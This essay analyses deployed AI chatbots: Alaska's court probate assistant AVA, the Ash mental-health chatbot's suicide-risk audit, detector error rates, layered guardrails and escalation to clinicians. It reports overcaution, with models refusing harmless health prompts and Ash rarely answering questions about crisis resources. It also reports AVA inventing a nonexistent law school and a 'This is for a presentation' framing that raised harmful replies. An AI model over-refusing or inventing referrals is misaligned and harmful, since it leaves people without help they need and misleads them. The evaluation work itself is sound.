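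AVA was hard to build despite its narrow scope. The team planned to finish in three months but took well over a year, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026). When testers asked an early version where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, but Alaska has no law school. Aubrie Souza, a court consultant on the project, told NBC News that the team had trouble with made-up answers like this whichever model it used. Thomson Reuters reported that the team had compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

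The invented law school is an especially bad error because the chatbot made it when it should have referred the user to a person. There are few correct referrals, so a model doesn't need to write them. The court could avoid the error by having the chatbot send a fixed, staff-checked list of legal-help organisations whenever someone asks for help.

Many of AVA's users would be grieving, and testers also complained that they were tired of hearing that people were sorry for their loss, so the team removed most of the sympathy. An overlay that required empathy, like the illustrative one from Ramnauth and colleagues, would have enforced the sympathy these testers disliked.

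#### Ninety-one questions, then sixteen

The team wrote 91 test questions on probate, and people compared AVA's answers with the approved content. Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026) explains that LawDroid, the company that built AVA, used the results to refine AVA's answers. Reviewing all 91 took too long, so the team cut the list to 16, or 15 by the podcast's count. The shorter list included questions that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones and some that users were likely to ask often.

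A short list like this helps developers notice when an update breaks something that used to work, but it can't establish that the chatbot is accurate. Even if the questions were a random sample and AVA answered all 16 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 17%. With 91 correct answers out of 91, that upper limit would be about 3%. The questions weren't random, and the developers had adjusted AVA to answer them, so its error rate on new questions could be higher still.

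Checking answers takes staff time, which is a difficulty for small public bodies even when the system itself is cheap to run. In one configuration, 20 questions to AVA cost about 11 cents, but a person has to judge the answers whenever the team changes the model or the prompt. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, had hoped AVA could do what the staff of the court's self-help service do. She told NBC News that the team had lowered that goal because of inaccurate and incomplete answers. The court released AVA in January 2026.

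AVA's transcripts could eventually provide better evidence than the test questions. The court keeps the transcripts to improve AVA's answers and says it may have outside organisations audit the quality of the answers and publish a report.

### Refusal before a deadline

A strict scope protects a service from giving bad advice, but it can also leave users without help. The woman with the notice has two days to apply to the tribunal. If the chatbot tells her only that it can't give legal advice, the service will log a correct refusal even if she misses the deadline because of it.

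A service could prevent this by requiring that, if a user has mentioned an official notice or decision, every refusal include the relevant time limit and a way to reach someone who can help before it expires. Code can insert approved text, but a fact extractor still has to recognise the notice. If the extractor can't identify the type of notice, the service can ask the user to look for a date on the letter.

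The contact also has to be available before the user's deadline, so the service needs opening hours as well as phone numbers. With the user's permission, it should also pass on the facts she has already given. Otherwise she has to explain everything again, and the adviser may not learn that she shares a kitchen with the landlord.

Some users in the GOV.UK Chat pilots wanted to speak to an adviser with access to their personal information. GDS didn't offer this but says it is working on a way to transfer people to the right department within the same chat. Until then, people whose cases are too specific for the chatbot have to find the department's phone line themselves.

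New York City announced a proposed rule on October 20, 2026 that would require companies using automated customer service to disclose it and let customers speak to a person instead (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The systems would also have to provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner" and avoid giving irrelevant or incorrect information. Help that reached a tenant after the deadline to contest a notice wouldn't be timely.

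## What deployment records and error rates show

Reporters could test New York's MyCity chatbot by asking it questions, but failures in a mental-health service happen in private conversations, so outsiders depend on what the company publishes. *Beyond Simulations* includes an audit of 20,000 real conversations with the mental-health chatbot Ash. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, employs four of the paper's six authors and helped fund a fifth author's research. The transcripts are private, so other researchers can't check the audit's labels.

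### The Ash audit

Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-injury. The runtime guardrail is a pair of detectors that display a banner with crisis resources. The company also trained the chatbot itself to recognise risk and offer the same resources in its replies. The researchers wanted to know how often neither safeguard offered these resources to a person at risk.

The team randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An LLM judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The team counted a flagged conversation as handled if the guardrail had already caught it. Psychologists reviewed the rest of the flagged conversations.

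| Conversations | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| The judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| The guardrail had caught | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists reviewed | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| The chatbot had offered crisis resources | 42 | 35 |
| Neither safeguard had worked | 3 | 0 |

The guardrail missed 80 conversations with a confirmed risk, but the chatbot, Ash, offered crisis resources in 77 of them. One of the missed conversations involved a private code. The user had told Ash that certain shapes and symbols stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and that colours showed how strong the urge was, with red for "about to do it". Later the user wrote only in the code. The guardrail didn't flag these messages, but Ash recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

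All three complete misses involved self-injury. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact a person but gave no hotline. In the third, Ash calmed a user who wanted to cut herself, and she later wrote that the urge had gone away. That may have been a good conversation, but it still counted as a failure because it contained no crisis resource.

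#### Choosing the denominator

The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But psychologists found no risk in 264 of those 800, and nobody reviewed the 456 that the guardrail had caught. The methods section defines the failure rate as a share of conversations with a confirmed risk, which would make it 3 of 80, or 3.75%. That figure is too high, because those 80 include only conversations the guardrail had missed. If all 456 caught conversations also involved a real risk, the rate would be 3 of 536, or 0.56%. The true rate for the flagged conversations is between 0.56% and 3.75%.

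The audit could also have missed cases that the judge didn't flag. To check, psychologists reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing the judge's or the guardrail's verdicts. They found six with a risk, and Ash had offered resources in all six. The researchers calculate that at most 0.5% of all conversations contain a missed risk. This limit is correct but not very reassuring, because only about 1% of the conversations contained a risk, so even a chatbot that never offered crisis resources would fail in only about 1% of conversations. Six successes out of six are compatible with missing up to 39% of people at risk.

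The random sample also suggests that the guardrail alone performed poorly. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations (about 200) involved a risk, the guardrail's 80 confirmed misses would be 40% of those. The estimate rests on six cases, so it could easily be far off. But even if every conversation the guardrail caught was a real risk, it missed 15% of the risky conversations the judge flagged. The way the company trained the chatbot seems to explain much of Ash's good overall result.

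#### Benchmark results

The researchers also compared Ash with six general-purpose models on four published tests. Ash ran without its guardrail, and the other models ran without system prompts or their products' safeguards. On 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, each repeated 100 times, Ash gave harmful replies 6.2% of the time, while the other models ranged from 17.2% to 52.0%. When the user added "This is for a presentation," Ash's rate roughly doubled to 12.3%. The other models' rates rose to between 30.7% and 75.7%, except for GPT-5.2's, which fell slightly to 39.3%.

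Ash's advantage is large, but repeating a prompt 100 times gives little evidence of how a model would handle a different prompt, so the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 3,000. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on two of the other tests, so those tests don't help distinguish current models.

### Harmful replies from models without a guardrail

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025), accepted by JMIR Mental Health, tested five models for the harmful replies that a guardrail needs to catch. The researchers, who work at universities and research institutes or as independent practitioners, sent each model about 2,000 user messages from 12 public datasets, three times each and with no system prompt. GPT-4o mini, one of the five models, then scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5, using criteria that the team's psychologists and people with lived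 experience of mental illness had helped to write.

| Harmful replies | All messages | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 1.14% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 6.40% | 17.51% |

The first column makes the models look safer than they are for people in a crisis, because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. The judge is also too imprecise to separate the better models. Its scores came within one point of a human expert's 84% of the time, while two experts came within one point of each other 95% of the time. Grok 4 Fast failed on self-harm too often for the judge's imprecision to explain. All five models date from 2025 or earlier. Each reply answered a single message, so the rates don't show how these models behave in a long conversation.

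Other evaluations of deployed services are less encouraging than the Ash audit. The scoping review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that crisis protocols were inconsistent and that several of the studies it covered had no way of identifying a crisis. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, cite a test in which none of 29 chatbots met the criteria for acceptable detection and management of suicidal thoughts.

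### Why most alarms are false

Sword Health's crisis layer had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85 in conversations with simulated patients. If 1% of 10,000 conversations involve a risk, a layer with those rates flags 92 of the 100 risky conversations and 15% of the 9,900 safe ones, or 1,485. Only 92 of the 1,577 alarms, or 5.8%, are correct.

Raising sensitivity to 1.00 would hardly help, because only 6.3% of alarms would be real. Specificity matters far more when risk is rare. The judge in the Ash audit wrongly flagged 5 of the 594 safe conversations in the random sample, a specificity of 0.992. If the crisis layer matched that specificity, about 54% of its alarms would be real.

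The share of alarms that are real also depends on who uses the service. When Glasner and colleagues screened adults joining a trial of the chatbot Sona, 13% reported recent thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. If 13% of conversations involved a risk, almost half of the crisis layer's alarms would be real at its original rates.

#### Users, conversations and messages

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people a week (Dataconomy, 2025). OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

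OpenAI's post doesn't give a rate for conversations. heise's *ChatGPT*, a news report on these figures, reports the 0.15% of users as 0.15% of conversations, but the two can be very different. If people average ten conversations a week and each person at risk shows signs in only one of them, the rate is 0.015% of conversations. It reaches 0.15% only if they show signs in all ten.

A detector's error rates also depend on whether they are measured over whole conversations or single turns. The sensitivity of 0.92 and specificity of 0.85 are for whole conversations. For single turns, the same layer had a sensitivity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.96.

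| Unit | Share at risk | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 0.015% to 0.15% | 0.09% to 0.9% |
| Messages | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| Users, with ten conversations each | 0.15% | 0.2% |

The figure for users is low because false alarms accumulate across conversations. If each safe conversation independently has a 15% chance of a false alarm, about 80% of users who are not at risk would trigger at least one false alarm over ten conversations.

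These calculations are not a forecast for ChatGPT, because the layer's specificity comes from simulated conversations with people who had problems to talk about. A detector would probably raise far fewer false alarms about recipes and homework. But if 0.15% of conversations involved a risk, only about 15% of alarms would be real even with a specificity of 0.992. OpenAI's estimates also come from its own detectors, and the company warns that small changes in measurement can change the estimates a lot.

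How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm does. At a 1% risk rate, the crisis layer would raise 16 false alarms for each real one. If an alarm makes the chatbot ask a direct question, 16 people answer an unnecessary question for each real alarm. If it sends the conversation to a clinician who takes ten minutes to read it, screening 10,000 conversations creates 263 hours of work. In September, a single flag from the Ash team's judge was enough for a review, and psychologists found no risk in 84% of the conversations they read. The team raised the threshold to three flags in December because it couldn't keep up with the reviews.

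### How errors add up over a long conversation

If a chatbot makes a serious mistake on 0.5% of turns and the mistakes are independent, a 100-turn conversation has a 39% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

The mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one 100-turn conversation in 20 has an error rate of 10% per turn, and the others have no errors. The average is still 0.5%, but only about 5% of conversations contain a mistake, with around ten in each. At the same average, the share of conversations with at least one mistake could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%, depending on how the mistakes cluster.

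Errors cluster in harder subjects, as Grok 4 Fast's results on self-harm show, and at harder stages of a crisis. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested four models on 2,160 simulated crises. Three of the four got much worse at the most extreme stage of the homicide scenarios, and they also did relatively poorly with early, subtle signs of distress. One bad reply can also lead to another, because the model reads its earlier replies before it writes the next one.

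OpenAI said that when its filters failed to block content they should have blocked, the classifier had usually rated the content as less serious than it was. If someone habitually plays down their distress, the classifier may therefore miss it on every turn of a conversation.

The crisis layer's two sensitivities hint at this. If it caught 57% of risky turns and its misses were independent, it would catch 92% of conversations with three risky turns and 99% of those with six. Its measured sensitivity for whole conversations was 92%, so the misses must have clustered if the simulated patients typically wrote more than three risky messages.

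### When a second layer helps

The effect of adding a second detector depends on how a service combines the two detectors' results. Suppose each detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Either one can raise the alarm | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Both must agree | 0.81 | 0.998 |

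Only the second arrangement protects better against missed crises, but it almost doubles false alarms. The crisis layer's pass-gate uses the third arrangement.

The gain also shrinks quickly if the detectors share a blind spot. Suppose 5% of people at risk write in a way that neither detector recognises, and each detector misses another 5% at random. Each catches about 90% of people at risk, but together they miss 5.3%, rather than the 1% they would miss if their errors were independent. Adding a third or fourth detector with the same blind spot would not bring that below 5%.

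Detectors are more likely to miss the same cases if they run on the same base model, were trained on the same labels or read the same text. Ash's two safeguards differ in ways that make this less likely. The guardrail's detectors read only what the user writes, while the chatbot has a psychology-focused base model and follows the conversation. The chatbot offered resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that the guardrail missed, which is good evidence that the two don't fail together very often. But the paper doesn't report how often the chatbot offered resources in the 456 conversations that the guardrail caught, so it isn't clear whether the chatbot did worse on the ones the guardrail missed.

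The audit can also miss cases. The researchers estimate that 3 to 5.5 of the 20,000 conversations contained a missed risk, with the higher figure allowing for cases the judge failed to flag. That adjustment assumes Ash was as likely to help the people the judge overlooked as the people it flagged, but Ash could easily also miss a disclosure that was too obscure for the judge to detect.

#### Groups hidden in an average

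Language is an obvious source of shared blind spots. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.94 for 95% of the people at risk and 0.54 for the other 5% would still have an overall sensitivity of 0.92. That 5% might be people who write in a second language or use unfamiliar slang. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues break their results down by type of crisis, which revealed the problem with self-harm. The Ash audit gives its failure rates for all users together. Its random sample included six people at risk, far too few to compare languages or age groups, and the researchers acknowledge that users who agree to share data may differ from those who don't.

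### The cost of too much caution

A system can also fail by refusing to help. To build *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 2,306 harmful health prompts as harmless ones that still sounded risky. They kept the 31,920 rewrites that at least four of seven guard models judged harmless. Lyu and colleagues found that their fail-closed filter blocked 16% of replies to these prompts.

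Zhang and colleagues then gave the prompts to thirty models. On the hardest 1,000, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 49.7% and Gemini 3 Pro refused 46.9%. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B refused 81.1%, while three of the Qwen models refused almost nothing. The hard set contains only prompts that at least ten of these same models had refused, which guarantees an average refusal rate of at least a third. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often people meet a refusal in ordinary use. The prompts are also not all clearly harmless, since up to three of the seven guard models could have objected to any one of them.

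Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger frontier models refuse more often, but their table only partly supports this. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-5 mini, and Qwen-Max refused one prompt in a thousand.

Safer models don't always refuse more harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, OR-Bench, on which safety and refusal of harmless requests had a correlation of 0.878. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models controlling a simulated health-care robot and found no significant correlation between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions. Some models make fewer errors of both kinds, so a service can benefit from choosing one of them. After that, changing a detector's threshold still reduces one kind of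 error at the expense of the other.

A refusal rate also gives every refusal the same weight. *IatroBench* (2026) criticises benchmarks that count refusing to tell a joke the same as refusing to triage a patient, and scores each omission by how urgent the case is.

Ash may be too cautious when answering questions about suicide. One of the four benchmark tests used 30 such questions to measure how often each model answered directly. When asked which online resources are best for someone who has been having suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly 25% of the time, compared with 74% to 100% for the other models. It almost never told users which state has the highest suicide rate. The researchers say this could reflect sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance, and that clinicians would need to rate the replies. A direct answer to the question about resources seems clearly better for a person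 looking for help.

Extra caution doesn't have to spoil ordinary conversations. OpenAI reports that users in internal tests showed no meaningful preference between everyday ChatGPT replies written with and without the company's notes about earlier warning signs. That result doesn't cover people whom a note had wrongly marked as at risk.

### From an alarm to a person

Clinicians can respond quickly to an alarm and still not reach the person at risk. In the Sona study, the first group of 624 people answered a screening questionnaire. In the second group of 650, a language model also checked people's chats for signs of risk. Clinicians followed up every alarm by phone, making their first attempt about 11 minutes after the alarm on average. They reached 31% of the people with an alarm in the first group and 42% in the second, after adding text messages.

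If clinicians reach 42% of the people who trigger an alarm, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.92 would put 39% of people at risk in touch with a clinician. Perfect detection would raise that share only to 42%, whereas reaching 60% of the people who trigger an alarm would raise it to 55% with the same detector. The service gave crisis resources even to people nobody could reach, but it couldn't tell whether those people used the resources.

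The 11 minutes also exclude any delay between a disclosure and the end of the conversation, because Sona's language model reads the transcript only after the chat has ended. Someone who discloses a plan early in a long chat depends on the chatbot's own response until then. Human cover was also limited to five days a week.

Glasner and colleagues say that the effect of these procedures on clinical outcomes still needs research. Their study had no comparison group, and neither did *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot in which symptoms of depression and anxiety fell. In that pilot, 8% of participants triggered a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that none required outreach.

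*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* describes early randomised trials of generative therapy chatbots that found significant reductions in symptoms, and Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, describe an exploratory randomised trial that Woebot Health ran. But a trial that compares people who have a chatbot with people who don't can't separate the guardrail's effect from the chatbot's. Symptom scores are also a poor measure of a crisis guardrail, because it matters only to the few participants who reach a crisis.

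### Less harm or false assurance

Many people will talk to chatbots about suicide whether or not anyone approves, and for them an imperfect guardrail is much better than none. If 1.2 million people at risk each received one reply a week, and 0.35% of those replies were harmful, as with GPT-5 nano's answers about suicidal thoughts, about 4,200 people a week would receive a harmful reply. A filter that stopped only half of those replies would still prevent harm. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues are right that a low rate of harmful replies doesn't show that a model is ready for clinical use, but that is a reason to add safeguards as well as to be cautious.

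The opposing worry is that a guardrail will change what people do. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 10% of 1,000 conversations with people at risk, and a guardrail cuts that to 4%. If the operator then trusts the system enough to take on 3,000 conversations, the number it mishandles rises from 100 to 120. Whether those people are worse off depends on where they would have gone otherwise. The chatbot may still be an improvement for someone who would have had no help, but Tessa's users were losing a helpline staffed by people.

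The way companies report errors can also create false confidence. The three conversations that both of Ash's safeguards missed make up 0.015% of the audit, but a clinic choosing a product needs to know the failure rate among people at risk, which is almost impossible to infer from that figure.

False alarms can also do harm if the response is drastic. Under Sona's protocol, clinicians could ask local emergency services to check on someone at acute risk whose safety they couldn't confirm. A service that did this after every automatic alarm would send officers to many people who were in no danger, and some of those people would probably stop telling the chatbot the truth.

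These error rates justify adding a guardrail to a chatbot that people will use anyway, as long as the system responds to an uncertain alarm by asking a question first. They don't justify replacing a staffed helpline, because the Ash audit measured whether people received crisis resources but didn't measure whether they were safer afterwards.
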